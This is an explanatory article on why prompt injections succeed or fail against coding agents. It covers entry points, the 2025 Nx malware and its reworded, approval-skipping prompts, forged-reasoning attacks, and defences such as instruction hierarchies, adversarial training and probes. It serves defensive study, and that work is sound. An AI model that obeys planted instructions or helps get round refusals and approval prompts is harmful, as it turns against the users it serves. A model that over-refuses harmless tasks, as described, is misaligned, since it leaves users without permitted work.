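# Why prompt injections succeed or fail against tool-using coding agents

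## How coding agents work and how injected instructions reach them

A coding agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools for reading and writing files, running commands and fetching web pages. Programmers use agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Cursor and GitHub Copilot to fix bugs, add features and set up projects, often with little supervision. The model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, assembles the model's input, carries out its requests and enforces permissions. Anthropic also counts the loop itself as part of the harness.

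Much of what a coding agent reads was written by people the user doesn't know. Prompt injection is text from someone other than the user or the developer that the model treats as an instruction. If a chatbot obeys such text, the user can discard the bad answer, but a coding agent may run a command before anyone has looked at it. For this reason, *Your AI, My Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) treats injection into coding tools as a threat to the whole machine.

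### One pass through the loop

Suppose a user clones a repository, copying someone else's project onto her computer, and asks the agent to set it up so she can run it.

The harness starts by assembling the context, which is all the text the model receives when choosing its next step. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's Codex does this. The context opens with a system message, the definitions of the available tools and base instructions. Codex then adds a message about the sandbox (the operating system's limits on what commands can touch) and when to ask permission, followed by standing instructions gathered from several sources and a note of the current folder. The user's request comes last, so even a one-sentence request follows a long stretch of text that the user did not write.

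From this the model produces either a final reply or a tool call, which is a structured request for the harness to run a tool with given arguments. The first call here will probably be to read the README, the file that describes the project. Before running any tool, the harness checks the call against its permissions. In Claude Code's Manual mode, reading a file inside the project needs no permission, while an edit or most shell commands bring up a prompt where the user allows or denies the action. The user can also store an allow rule, for example for the project's test command, so that matching calls run without a prompt. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* also describes an Auto mode, in which a second model reviews most actions in the user's place. Interactive terminal sessions now start in Auto mode by default.

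After the tool runs, the harness appends its output to the context. Bolin shows that the new context begins with an exact copy of the old one, and the harness sends all of it to the model again. The README then comes after the user's request, and it will still be there many steps later unless the context fills up and the harness replaces it with a summary.

Next the model proposes a command to install the packages that the README lists. The harness checks the command, runs it and adds the output to the context. If the installation fails because a library is missing, the harness adds the error message too, and the model tries another way. Refusals also enter the context. According to Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, the model receives a rejection message instead of a result when a call is denied, and it then typically tries something different or reports that it could not proceed. The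 loop ends when the model answers without a tool call, which may take two passes or several dozen.

By then the agent has read a README, the output of an installer and an error message, and the user wrote none of them.

### Why instructions and data arrive together

The model receives all this as a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments in which it processes text. Other software has had trouble with this kind of mixture. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a web form that expects a name, and the database runs it. Programmers fixed this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the value to the database separately, so that the database cannot interpret the value as a command.

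David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written in December 2025 for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that the resemblance between the two attacks is misleading. A database handles commands and values differently, but a language model uses all its input to predict the next token and has no separate channel for data. He doubts that anyone will ever completely fix this vulnerability, and prefers to think of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component with authority that someone without authority can trick into using that authority. He therefore advises designers to assume that the model will sometimes be fooled and to limit what it can do.

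Instead of a boundary, the model gets role labels, which mark each stretch of text as a system message, a user's message, the model's own output or a tool result. Some roles are supposed to outrank others. In Codex, the order from highest to lowest is system, developer, user and assistant. According to Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, a tool label is intended to mean that the model should use the content but never obey it.

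The harness and the model's provider write the labels, and whoever wrote a README does not, so in a properly built system each label correctly records the channel through which its text arrived. Models are trained to respect the labels, but no mechanism forces them to. Ye and colleagues examined the internals of four models with 20 to 120 billion parameters and found that the models still represented text phrased like a user's request mostly as user text, even inside a tool label. The researchers leave open whether larger models do the same.

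Even a model that respected every label would lack information it needs, because labels show how text arrived, not who wrote it. A README gets the same tool label whether it comes from a trusted colleague or an attacker. A project instruction file that came with a cloned repository may carry the user label even if the user has never opened it.

The set-up task is also difficult because the user has asked the agent to follow the steps in the README. An agent that never followed instructions in tool output couldn't set up anything. The model has to separate the steps that serve the user's request from a step that serves somebody else, without a label to tell them apart.

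### Where strangers can write

Early work on prompt injection assumed that the attacker was the person typing. In this direct form, a visitor to a company's chatbot might enter text meant to override the company's instructions. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, gave the first full account of indirect injection, in which the attacker plants text where an application is likely to retrieve it, without ever using the application. They compared processing such text to running a stranger's code. They demonstrated attacks on Bing's chat, code-completion tools and test applications built on GPT-4. Those systems have long since been replaced, but the paper had already listed web pages and imported repository code as carriers.

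When a coding agent runs on a programmer's own machine, indirect injection is the kind to worry about, because the programmer can already run any command she likes. A case between direct and indirect injection occurs when a user copies text from a stranger's page and pastes it into her request, so the agent receives it labeled as hers. Greshake and colleagues also list this case.

*Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) catalogues the places where injected text can enter, and the table lists the main ones. "Data" means the harness delivers the text as the result of a tool call, and "instruction" means it delivers the text as guidance for the model to follow.

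| Entry point | Who can write it | How the harness presents it |
|---|---|---|
| Code comments | Contributors to the project; authors of copied code and of packages it depends on | Data |
| READMEs and other documentation | The project's owner, and anyone whose change the owner accepts | Data, unless a rules file imports it |
| Issues and pull requests (bug reports and proposed changes) | On a public repository, usually anyone with an account | Data |
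| Web pages | The site's owner, and anyone who can post there | Data, sometimes only as a summary |
| Tool outputs | The author of the program, or whoever supplied the text it prints | Data |
| Rules files | Anyone who can commit to the project; authors of rules shared online | Instruction |
| Skills | The skill's publisher | Instruction |
| MCP server definitions | The server's publisher | Instruction, as part of the list of tools |

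The weakest attacker Maloyan and Namiot consider can post issues and comments in repositories and publish web pages, but cannot access private repositories or the agent's system prompt. That is enough for the first five rows. Skills and MCP servers take somewhat more effort, because the attacker has to publish a tool that people will install. A rules file doesn't require that effort, since anyone can put one in their own repository and wait for others to clone it.

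Rules files hold a project's standing instructions for agents, such as how to run the tests and which conventions to follow. Claude Code's is CLAUDE.md, though it can now read AGENTS.md, a file meant for other coding agents, instead. According to Anthropic's documentation, team members share these files through source control, and their content reaches the model as a user message directly after the system prompt. Codex likewise puts its standing instructions under the user role. An injection in a rules file therefore carries high authority, although Anthropic cautions that the model may not comply with everything in the file. A rules file can import other files, such as a README, whose text then loads at launch with the project's instructions. Liu and colleagues note that programmers also download rules files from public collections, usually without much vetting.

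A skill is a packaged set of instructions for a particular kind of task. Claude Code loads a skill's short description when a session starts but loads the full text only when it uses the skill, so an injection in the body of a skill may have no effect for weeks.

MCP servers are helper programs that give an agent extra tools through the Model Context Protocol. Each tool has a name and a description written by its publisher, which the model uses to decide when and how to call it. Codex puts these definitions near the top of the context, before the user's request. Claude Code at first loads only the tools' names and any general instructions from the server, and holds back most definitions until the model needs a particular tool. A server can also change its list of tools during a session. Bolin raises this as a caching problem, but it also affects security, because the description a user read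 when she installed the server may not be the one the model has now. Maloyan and Namiot list such a change of behaviour after approval as a separate attack.

For most web fetches, Claude Code has a separate model call process the page and passes only that call's answer to the main model, according to Anthropic's security documentation. Claude Code also summarises search results, which reduces the risk of injection, according to Anthropic's guidance on secure deployment. Some risk seems to remain, because the separate call still processes the raw page and its output enters the main model's context.

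Injected instructions can also reach an agent through its own notes, which are easy to overlook as an entry point because outsiders don't write to them directly. Claude Code keeps notes on things such as build commands and preferences, and loads the beginning of them at the start of every session. If injected text gets into those notes, it persists after the conversation in which the agent first read it.

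### Attacks that are easily mistaken for prompt injection

The example of the cloned repository can also show how prompt injection differs from three other problems with coding agents that need different remedies.

In jailbreaking, the user is the attacker and tries to persuade the model to produce something its maker trained it to refuse, such as working malware. Jailbreaking and prompt injection overlap in technique, since both may involve text that claims more authority than it has, and Ye and colleagues count some jailbreaks as prompt injections for that reason. But a jailbreak helps the user get around the provider's policy, while an indirect injection works against the user.

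A repository's configuration can include settings that start programs. If the harness acts on malicious settings when the user opens the folder, the attacker's program runs before the model has read anything. Liu and colleagues mention acknowledged flaws in Claude Code and Copilot that let attackers run commands before the tool had asked whether the user trusted the folder. Even a model that resisted every injection would not have prevented this, so such flaws have to be fixed in the harness.

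The poisoned environment is harder to tell apart from prompt injection, because the model reads the attacker's material and takes the harmful step itself. In August 2026 the security researcher Johann Rehberger published an attack on Claude Code's Auto mode in which the agent unpacked a stranger's files, then ran code that loaded one of them without the agent noticing. Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, first presented this as prompt injection. A commenter objected that the model had never followed an instruction from the attacker, and Willison agreed, calling it a "confused environment attack" instead. The same thing could happen in the set-up example if the project's installation script did what the README describes but also did something else. The agent would be doing what its user asked, and a human programmer who ran the same script would fare no better. Limiting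 what the script can reach helps against this kind of attack, but teaching the model to ignore strangers' instructions does not.

### Three groups of causes

An indirect injection does harm only if three conditions are met. The model has to treat the planted text as something to act on. The payload, meaning the injected text and any file or code it relies on, has to work and suit its surroundings. And the permissions have to let the action through, whether because an allow rule covers it, the user or the automatic reviewer approves it, or no sandbox blocks it.

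## The steps an injection must pass: the Nx malware of August 2025

Before the three conditions for harm can be met, the planted text has to reach the agent. The model then has to follow it, the permissions have to allow the resulting action, and the action has to do what the attacker wanted.

An injection may never reach the agent. In a test from *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026), a user asked an agent what meetings she had that week. When the injected text was in the calendar tool's reply, the agent's next step was to email the attacker's address. When the researchers moved the text to the contacts tool, the agent answered from the calendar and never looked up a contact, so the text never entered its context. A payload in a file that a coding agent has no reason to open would fail for the same reason. Such failures don't show that the model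 can resist injections, and a test that counts them as blocked attacks makes the model look safer than it is.

Any measurement of how often a model follows injected text therefore has to start when the text arrives. *The Window Is in the Reasoning* (2026) describes a method that exactly rebuilds the agent's context at the first step containing the injected tool output, then lets the agent continue from there several times. The share of continuations in which the agent complies at any later point estimates how likely it is to follow the text once it has read it. The method needs no access to the model's internals, so it also works on commercial models.

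### The chain as a formula

Let R stand for the text reaching the agent, F for the model following it, A for the permissions allowing the action, and W for the action working as the attacker intended. Then

P(success) = P(R) × P(F | R) × P(A | R, F) × P(W | R, F, A)

where the vertical bar means "given that". Take the example of the cloned repository again, with numbers invented for the purpose. Suppose the agent reads the planted text 90% of the time and follows it in 5% of the cases where it reads it. The permissions let half of the resulting actions through, and 80% of those work. The attack then succeeds with a probability of 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.018, or 1.8%.

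That is low for any one user, but if a thousand people set up the project this way, the attacker can expect about 18 successes. A defender can lower the attacker's chance of success at any step. Cutting the rate at which the model follows the text from 5% to 1% lowers the total to 0.36%, and so does cutting the rate of permission from 50% to 10%.

Real attacks rarely come with figures for every step, but *LLMail-Inject* (2025) is an exception. In this contest, participants wrote emails meant to make a simulated user's assistant call its email-sending tool without authorisation. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (Hashmi, Patel and Yin, 2026) sorts more than 460,000 submissions by how far each one got. The assistant retrieved about 98% of them. Defences detected 49.66% of all submissions after retrieval, and another 46.80% got past the defences but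 produced no tool call. Others produced a tool call with the wrong content (0.71%) or the wrong recipient (0.27%), and 0.72% did everything the attacker wanted. The contest used models that are now out of date, so the rates are historical. But every percentage is a share of the same set of submissions, so readers can follow the losses from one step to the next.

*Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026), a more recent test, also reports its outcomes as shares of a single set of runs. Of 14,560 runs, 68.4% ended in an explicit refusal. In another 21.6%, the attacker's content reached the model, but the run didn't meet the criteria for even partial success. The attack succeeded fully in 5.6%. Scoring the same runs a second way barely changed the rate of full success (5.3%) but raised partial compliance from 2.0% to 7.3%, so the figures for any such chain of steps depend partly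 on how researchers define each outcome.

*The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) divides the chain more finely, adding stages after the first harmful action, such as surviving into later sessions and spreading to other systems. Of twelve incidents from 2024 that it covers, five survived into later sessions and two reached five stages. In the formula, W covers all of these added stages.

### Why the factors are not independent

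The formula is exact only if each factor describes the attacks that got past the earlier steps. Multiplying the rate at which a model follows injections in one study by the rate at which users approve bad actions in another gives the wrong result when the same thing affects both rates. For example, wording that makes a command look like a routine part of project setup can lead the model to propose the command and then the user to approve it. An attack that fools the agent may also fool an automatic reviewer.

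Another example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose half of all payloads are crude and half are well disguised. The model follows 1% of the crude ones and 9% of the disguised ones, and the user approves 10% of the resulting actions when the payload is crude and 90% when it is disguised. The averages are still 5% and 50%, as in the first example. But nine in ten of the actions the user sees now come from disguised payloads, so she approves 82% of them overall. With the other two factors unchanged, the attack succeeds about 3% of the time instead of 1.8%. Multiplying the averages would therefore miss more than a third of the successful attacks.

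### How the Nx attack worked

In August 2025 an attacker targeted Nx, a JavaScript build tool downloaded several million times a week. The attacker used AI coding tools on many real machines and left behind enough data for outsiders to see where the attempts failed.

The attack began without a language model, through a flaw in an automated check on pull request titles. According to the Nx team's account in *S1ngularity* (Strumpflohner, 2025), the flaw let text in a title run as a command with the project's own permissions. The attacker exploited it to steal the token the team used to publish its packages on npm, the registry JavaScript programmers install software from. The team had already removed the faulty check from the project's main branch, but Kurmi (2025), in *s1ngularity*, explains that it remained in older branches, where the attacker could still trigger it.

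The first infected version appeared late in the evening of 26 August (UTC), and npm removed the infected releases of the main package about four hours later. Each infected version contained a script that ran automatically after installation. Some victims never chose to install anything, because certain versions of Nx's editor extension fetched the latest release to check its version number, which was enough to run the script. Wiz's *s1ngularity* (2025), an early analysis by a cloud-security company, also describes cases where the script ran on build servers.

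Gooding, Brown and van der Zee (2025) analyzed the script in *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools*. Ordinary code collected the victim's GitHub and npm tokens and the environment variables, where programmers often keep passwords and keys. The script also looked for the command-line tools of Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q. It ran any it found with the attacker's prompt and with flags that turn off requests for approval. The AI tool only had to search the disk and write down the locations of interesting files. Ordinary code then read those files and uploaded everything to a new public repository in the victim's own GitHub account.

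A conventional program can also search for files, so it isn't obvious why the attacker wanted a language model for this. Wiz's follow-up analysis, *s1ngularity's Aftermath*, suggests that AI made the malware more flexible and perhaps harder to detect, but also gave it more ways to fail. The attacker seems to have noticed the failures, because the prompt changed during the few hours of the attack. An early version named cryptocurrency wallets and key files. In another, the attacker claimed the task was part of an authorised security test, and a later one described a plain search for configuration files. Wiz found that the models' refusals mentioned the security testing. Changing the wording could also help the attack at one step and hurt it at another. When McCarty (2025) re-ran the prompts in *Analysing the AI used in the Nx Attack*, Claude refused the vaguer versions less often, but Gemini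 searched less of the disk when given them.

### A borderline case of injection

The malware started the AI tool itself and put the attacker's prompt where the user's request normally goes, so the model received it as a request from the user.

This makes Nx a borderline case of prompt injection. The text came from an outsider, and the models often acted on it. But it doesn't fit indirect injection, which *Blocking at the Boundary* (2026) associates with a harmless user task and permissions the agent already has. Here the user had given the agent no task, and the malware set the permissions when it started the tool. It also wasn't direct injection in the usual sense, because the user was the victim. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes the agent as a confused deputy used by malware on the same machine.

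Even a model that ignored every instruction in READMEs and web pages could have refused the Nx prompt only because of what it asked for, not because of where it appeared. The attack therefore can't show how well models resist text planted in a repository, but it does show how attacks fail once an instruction has reached the model.

### Where the attempts failed

Wiz collected leaked data from over a thousand of the more than 1,700 users whose secrets the malware had published. About half of the victims had at least one of the three AI tools installed, most often Claude. Some of the tools failed to run properly because the account had no credit left or because of problems with credentials or MCP server setup. In some cases, Claude's flag for skipping approval itself needed approval.

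Claude refused almost a quarter of its interactions. Amazon Q, which uses Claude models, behaved similarly. Gemini refused less often, but almost a quarter of its interactions failed because it was restricted by default to the directories of the current workspace. This restriction applied even though the malware had switched off the approval prompts.

With all three tools, many of the searches that did run covered only Nx's own directory and found the same 14 or 15 harmless files. According to Wiz, the AI part of the malware got data out in under a quarter of cases. The roughly 20,000 stolen files contained fewer than 100 distinct valid secrets, mostly keys for AI services and cloud platforms. Wiz had seen no successful theft of cryptocurrency data, which the first prompt had been written to find.

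These shares shouldn't be multiplied together, because "about half" is a share of victims, the refusals are a share of Claude interactions, and the directory limits are a share of Gemini interactions. A victim with both tools counts in both of the last two. Wiz doesn't say what "under a quarter of cases" is a share of. Its sample contained 250 cases with leaked files among over a thousand victims, so the figure may be a share of all victims, including the half who had no AI tool to abuse. If so, the AI part of the attack got files out for closer to half of the victims who did have one.

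GitGuardian, a company that searches public code for leaked credentials, reported in *the nx s1ngularity attack inside the credential leak* (2025) that 33% of compromised systems had an AI tool. The malware targeted such a tool on 366 systems, and 95 of them (26%) produced the list of files it requested. The 26% is close to Wiz's figure, but it doesn't settle the matter because it measures something else. A tool can write a list that contains nothing worth stealing.

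Both companies also used data that had appeared on GitHub. The malware could publish there only if the victim had GitHub's command-line tool installed and logged in, and nobody knows how many other people ran the script without having their data leaked. The refusal rates are for the models in use in August 2025, and Wiz doesn't give their exact versions.

The AI tools probably added little to the damage. GitGuardian counted 2,349 distinct secrets in the leaked repositories, while Wiz counted fewer than 100 valid ones from the files the AI tools had found. The samples differ, and about half of GitGuardian's secrets were still valid when it checked, but these differences don't explain such a wide gap. Ordinary code stole most of the secrets. Within days someone used the stolen GitHub tokens to make more than 6,700 private repositories public, from at least 480 accounts by Wiz's count, and better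 refusals by the models would not have prevented this.

### Where each defence acts

*LivePI* (2026) places defences before the model reads its input, before a tool runs, and after the tool returns its output. The check before a tool runs is the last one that can prevent a side effect, while a check on the output can only limit what follows. The table lists the main defences by the step of the chain they act on, along with what happened, or would probably have happened, in the Nx case.

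| Defence | Step it acts on | In the Nx case |
|---|---|---|
| Screening text before the model reads it | Reaching the agent | A filter on tool outputs would have missed a prompt that arrived as the user's request |
| Training the model to resist | Following the text | Claude refused almost a quarter of its interactions |
| Agent designs that keep untrusted text from choosing actions | Following the text | Probably no help, because the text took the place of the trusted request |
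| Approval prompts, allow rules and trust dialogs | Permission | The malware's flags switched off the approval prompts |
| Automatic reviewer | Permission | Useful only if the malware could not switch it off as well |
| Sandboxes and network limits | Permission; also the result, if stolen data cannot leave | Gemini's workspace limit, a related restriction, stopped almost a quarter of its interactions |
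| Fewer credentials within reach | The result | Less for the AI tools to find, and less for the ordinary code to steal |

For attacks like the one on Nx, *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* recommends isolating processes from each other, enforcing approval rules that other programs cannot bypass, and keeping fewer credentials on the machine. None of these measures depends on the model recognising the attack. The Nx team stopped using stored npm tokens and now requires a person to approve each release, which makes it harder for an infected package to reach anyone's machine.

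## Why a model follows or refuses an injected instruction

Suppose the agent setting up the cloned repository reads an instruction in the README to send the user's access keys to an outside address. A model could refuse either because it judges the act harmful, whoever requests it, or because it recognises that instructions in a README have no authority beyond getting the installation to work.

Suppose the line instead calls for one extra package, which the attacker controls. Real projects often need extra packages, so a model that checks only whether an act looks harmful will find nothing wrong, and harm refusal gives no protection. Recognising authority might help, but only if the model can tell that the step serves somebody other than the user.

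Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, built a public contest around harmful acts that resemble the agent's task. For example, an assistant looking for urgent email marks a message about a contract deadline as read, or a coding agent asked to fix a bug adds a backdoor. A model has no general reason to refuse to mark an email as read.

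Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 measures refusal of malicious user requests separately from resistance to injected instructions. In Claude Code, Opus 5 refused 89.0% of malicious user requests, and its predecessor, Opus 4.8, refused 89.4%. When the instruction came from text planted in a coding task, Opus 5 followed it in 0.56% of attempts and Opus 4.8 in 7.03%, both with extended thinking. The injection success rate fell about twelvefold, while the refusal rate barely changed. Some of that drop may come from the test itself, because the attacking program was tuned against earlier models.

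### Ranking the sources of instructions

Developers mostly teach models which instructions have authority through an instruction hierarchy, which ranks the sources in the context. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) distinguishes this hierarchy, which determines the instruction that prevails in a conflict, from ordinary instruction following, which is whether the model does what a given instruction asks.

Eric Wallace and others at OpenAI introduced the instruction hierarchy in 2024, ranking system messages first, then user messages, then tool results. According to *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), the OpenAI team trained GPT-3.5 on synthetic conflicts between the levels, using example answers and reinforcement learning from human feedback. GPT-3.5 is obsolete, but OpenAI still uses the hierarchy and has added a developer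 level between system and user.

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the rule exactly. Let B₀ be the set of all responses the model could give, and let Cᵢ be the responses allowed by the source at rank i. Going down the ranking,

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if the two sets overlap, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ if they do not.

An instruction from a lower-priority source can narrow the responses that higher-priority instructions allow, but it can't override those instructions. If the system message forbids revealing a PIN and the user asks for it, no response satisfies both, so the model follows the system message.

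The extra package in the README causes no such conflict, because the agent can install it and still give the user a working project. Taken literally, the rule allows this step. To refuse it, the model has to infer that the user doesn't want her machine to run code for a stranger's benefit, though she never said so.

Guo and colleagues trained the rule into GPT-5-Mini using simple tasks with a privileged instruction, such as keeping a password secret or answering in valid JSON. Each task has an empty slot for a lower-ranked message and a short program that grades the reply. An attacker model without safeguards writes a message for the slot, checks whether the current GPT-5-Mini violates the privileged instruction, and revises the message within a fixed budget. GPT-5-Mini receives a reward if its reply passes the grader.

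Some training tasks contain harmless requests that look forbidden, and the model fails these tasks if it refuses. When the researchers left them out, the model became slightly more robust, but its average helpfulness score in safety tests dropped from 77.3% to 61.3% because it had partly learned to refuse anything that looked suspicious.

Training on all the tasks raised average robustness over 16 tests from 84.1% to 94.1%. On OpenAI's own fixed set of prompt injections, the score rose from 44% to 100%, even though the training tasks mostly constrained what a reply could contain. People who could keep revising their attacks still broke the model on 11.7% of tasks, down from 36.2%, and an attacker model trained against the finished model steadily improved. The perfect score therefore measured resistance to the particular attacks in the fixed set. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference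 Time* (2026) cites several other evaluations, from 2024 and 2025, that found the instruction hierarchy brittle.

*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) treats training models to rank sources as one family of defences among several, but *When Context Gets Root* (2026) argues that ordinary conversation logs also teach this ranking, even when nobody intends it, because models in those logs usually obey the text in privileged roles. This makes the harness's labels more important, because a model that has learned the ranking well will give a stranger's rules file more weight if the harness delivers it under the user's label.

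### Training on injected examples

*SecAlign* (2024) trains a model to prefer an answer that ignores an injected instruction over one that follows it. A training example might ask for a recipe and give the name of a dish as data, with an unrelated question about the origins of yoga inserted into that data. The preferred answer gives the recipe, and the other discusses yoga. Nobody has to label the answers by hand, because the preferred answer is always the one that follows the original request. Both requests are harmless, so the model learns to attend to the source of an instruction rather than its harmfulness.

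The training minimises this quantity:

loss = −log σ( β log[π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)] − β log[π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)] )

Here x is the input with the injection, y⁺ is the desirable answer and y⁻ is the undesirable one. π is the probability the model in training assigns to an answer, and π₀ is the probability the original model assigned to it. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the comparison counts. The loss falls when y⁺ becomes more likely relative to y⁻ than it was in the original model.

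*Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) reports that SecAlign training could greatly reduce an agent's ability to complete tasks, even without an attack. Llama-3.3-70B, a model from late 2024, was tested on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks for tool-using agents. With no attack, it completed 59.8% of the tasks before the training and 6.2% after. SecAlign had always put the injection at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last, which in AgentDojo was often the user's request.

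The researchers put about half the injections at the beginning and had the original model write the sample answers so that training wouldn't also change the model's style. A later revision of the paper reports results for Qwen3.6-27B, released in April 2026. Attack success on AgentDojo fell from 26.7% to 2.2%, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell only from 89.7% to 87.6%.

Those attacks were set in advance. In a separate test, an attack that used the model's internals to search for effective text still succeeded 47.1% of the time against the retrained Llama model, down from 98.1% without the defence. Chen and colleagues conclude that prompt injection is not solved.

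### Training against an automated attacker

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) trains an attacker and its targets together. OpenAI created the training data by converting ordinary tasks into contests. The attacker may change one tool result or a small set of unprivileged files to achieve a goal such as leaking simulated private data or deleting a folder. It can test drafts on the defending model a limited number of times before submitting a final attack. Automatic checks reject attacks that a realistic outsider couldn't carry out.

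The attacker earns a reward if the defender follows the injected instruction. The defender earns one for resisting the instruction and finishing the user's task, so it can't earn the reward by refusing everything. The attacker faces a varied group of defenders, which keeps it from relying on the quirks of one model.

GPT-Red found working attacks on OpenAI's models up to GPT-5.5. In scenarios from the contest by Dziemian and colleagues, it found more successful attacks than the human participants had. OpenAI used GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6, which Wallace and colleagues call the company's most robust model so far.

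However, an outside test showed no sign of a large gain on attacks that weren't part of OpenAI's training. On a follow-up to the same contest, Anthropic put the chance of a successful attack within 15 attempts at 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 20.8% for GPT-5.5. Anthropic is a competitor, and the comparison doesn't isolate what GPT-Red added because OpenAI had already used earlier versions of the attacker to train models since GPT-5.2.

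The training rules also leave a gap for coding agents. They don't allow the attacker to alter privileged files such as the user's AGENTS.md, but a cloned repository can come with its own AGENTS.md.

### How models represent who is speaking

A model could earn the rewards described above by memorising what attacks look like, without learning where text comes from. Ye and colleagues separate these explanations because each predicts different behaviour. A model that identifies the source of a command should resist an injected one however it is worded, while a model that has memorised attacks should fail when the wording is new.

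The researchers wrapped identical passages of web text in five different role labels and trained a simple classifier to identify the label from a model's activations, the internal values it computes as it reads. Because the passages were the same under every label, the classifier couldn't learn to associate a role with a style. Yet on real conversations with the wrong labels, its answers mostly followed the style of the text. The result described earlier comes from this test.

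In a further test, an agent with shell access had to summarise a web page containing a command to upload a file of secrets. The command alone succeeded in 0–2% of attempts on every model but one. When the page also contained forged reasoning in the model's own style, success rose to 56–70%. The models included OpenAI's GPT-5 family from 2025.

In related chat tests, absurd justifications in forged reasoning worked almost as often as plausible ones (60% against 63%). Rewriting the forged reasoning in another style without changing the argument cut its success rate from 61% to 10%. The models seem to have accepted the text because its style resembled their own reasoning.

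Another experiment kept the command fixed and varied the text around it across 1,000 attempts. The attack success rate rose from 2% when the activations least resembled those for a user's message to 70% when the resemblance was strongest. The classifier could predict an attack's chance of success before the model had written anything.

Other researchers have found the same weakness. Forged reasoning had the highest success rate of the 27 strategies that Dziemian and colleagues identified, though most models in that contest had thinking switched off. GPT-Red also found it during training.

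Ye and colleagues conclude that current defences rely on memorisation. That goes somewhat beyond their evidence, because they examined the activations of only four models, none of them among the largest. OpenAI has since trained GPT-5.6 against an attacker that forges reasoning. If Ye and colleagues are right, this training may only give the model another pattern to memorise.

It is unclear whether a model should reason in text before acting. Reasoning gives it a chance to notice an injection, but also gives attackers a style to imitate in their injections. When Dziemian and colleagues re-ran successful attacks on Kimi K2, 30% worked with thinking on and 35% with it off. In Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.8, attacks succeeded less often with thinking in coding tests (7.0%, compared with 17.4% without) but more often in browser tests (31.5%, compared with 17.8% without). For Opus 5, the differences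 were small.

### Detectors that read activations

A classifier like the one Ye and colleagues built could also detect injections while the model reads a tool result, before the next tool call. If the text is labelled as tool output but the activations look like those for a user's message, the harness could hold the text back. Ye and colleagues raise this use as an open question. Their classifier needed no examples of attacks, only ordinary text under known labels. A detector trained on collected injections might work better on familiar attacks but would risk the same dependence on memorised patterns.

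Anthropic already runs what it calls prompt injection probes in many of its products. They inspect tool results before the model acts and flag content that looks like an injected instruction. That description could fit a detector that reads either activations or text. In the coding tests with thinking on, the probes lowered attack success from 0.56% to 0.18% on Opus 5 and from 7.03% to 2.09% on Opus 4.8.

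Even a low false-alarm rate causes problems because agents read so many tool results. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless tool results, and an agent reads 100 of them during a task. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If the harness removes the flagged text, the agent may lose an error message it needs. If the harness asks the user about it, the user will see warnings in most tasks, and nearly all of them will be false.

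Li and colleagues saw an extreme case of this with filters that read text. On tasks where outside material contained helpful instructions, two filters flagged so much that agents built on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, completed almost nothing.

### Why an agent can't ignore every instruction it reads

Li and colleagues designed their 60 tasks so that the agent always meets at least one helpful instruction from a third party on its way to the goal, such as a notice to log in before paying. Older tests seldom require this. In AgentDojo, only 6 of 97 tasks need the agent to change its plan in response to what it finds. A defence can therefore do well on AgentDojo by making the agent stick to its original plan and ignore everything else, but that approach would be useless in many real tasks.

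A coding agent depends on instructions in the text it reads, such as the setup steps in a README or an error message, which often names the command that will fix a failed installation. A user who asks the agent to set up a project implicitly permits it to follow some of the README's instructions, but she hasn't said how far that permission extends. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their training cannot protect an agent that has to decide which parts of its input to follow.

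Training can still teach a model to handle instructions without automatically obeying them. Chen and colleagues asked models to reword commands without carrying them out. Their retrained Llama model did this correctly 78.9% of the time, compared with 19.8% for the original. A coding agent needs more than this ability, because it also has to carry out some of the build steps it reads.

Some attacks leave no clue in the text. For example, two READMEs with identical wording might each ask for a package that the agent knows nothing about, where one package is harmless and the other steals keys. A model that sees the same context in both cases has no basis for treating them differently. If it installs the package, the attack works, and if it refuses, it can't set up the harmless project. Such attacks overlap with the poisoned environments described earlier, and the agent needs evidence about the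 package itself to detect them.

### Can training make injection rare enough?

Wallace and colleagues are the most hopeful about training. They write that robustness "remains far from solved", but expect each stronger defender to help train a stronger attacker, which then improves the next defender. They hope this cycle will let defences keep pace with more capable models and adversaries.

Anthropic argues that its tests are harder than real conditions. The attacker in the coding tests can tune its attacks to the scenarios and gets 200 attempts at each. A real attacker usually doesn't know the details of the target's setup and risks detection with every attempt. If that is right, a success rate below 1% in the tests should mean an even lower rate in real use. Anthropic still combines training with probes and a classifier that can block tool calls.

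Dziemian and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from their contest. One group of nearly identical attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model in the contest, succeeded on each of the other models 44% to 81% of the time. The researchers see a general weakness in how models follow instructions, and call for systems that limit what agents can do and keep untrusted text from controlling their actions. As described earlier, David C of the National Cyber Security Centre agrees.

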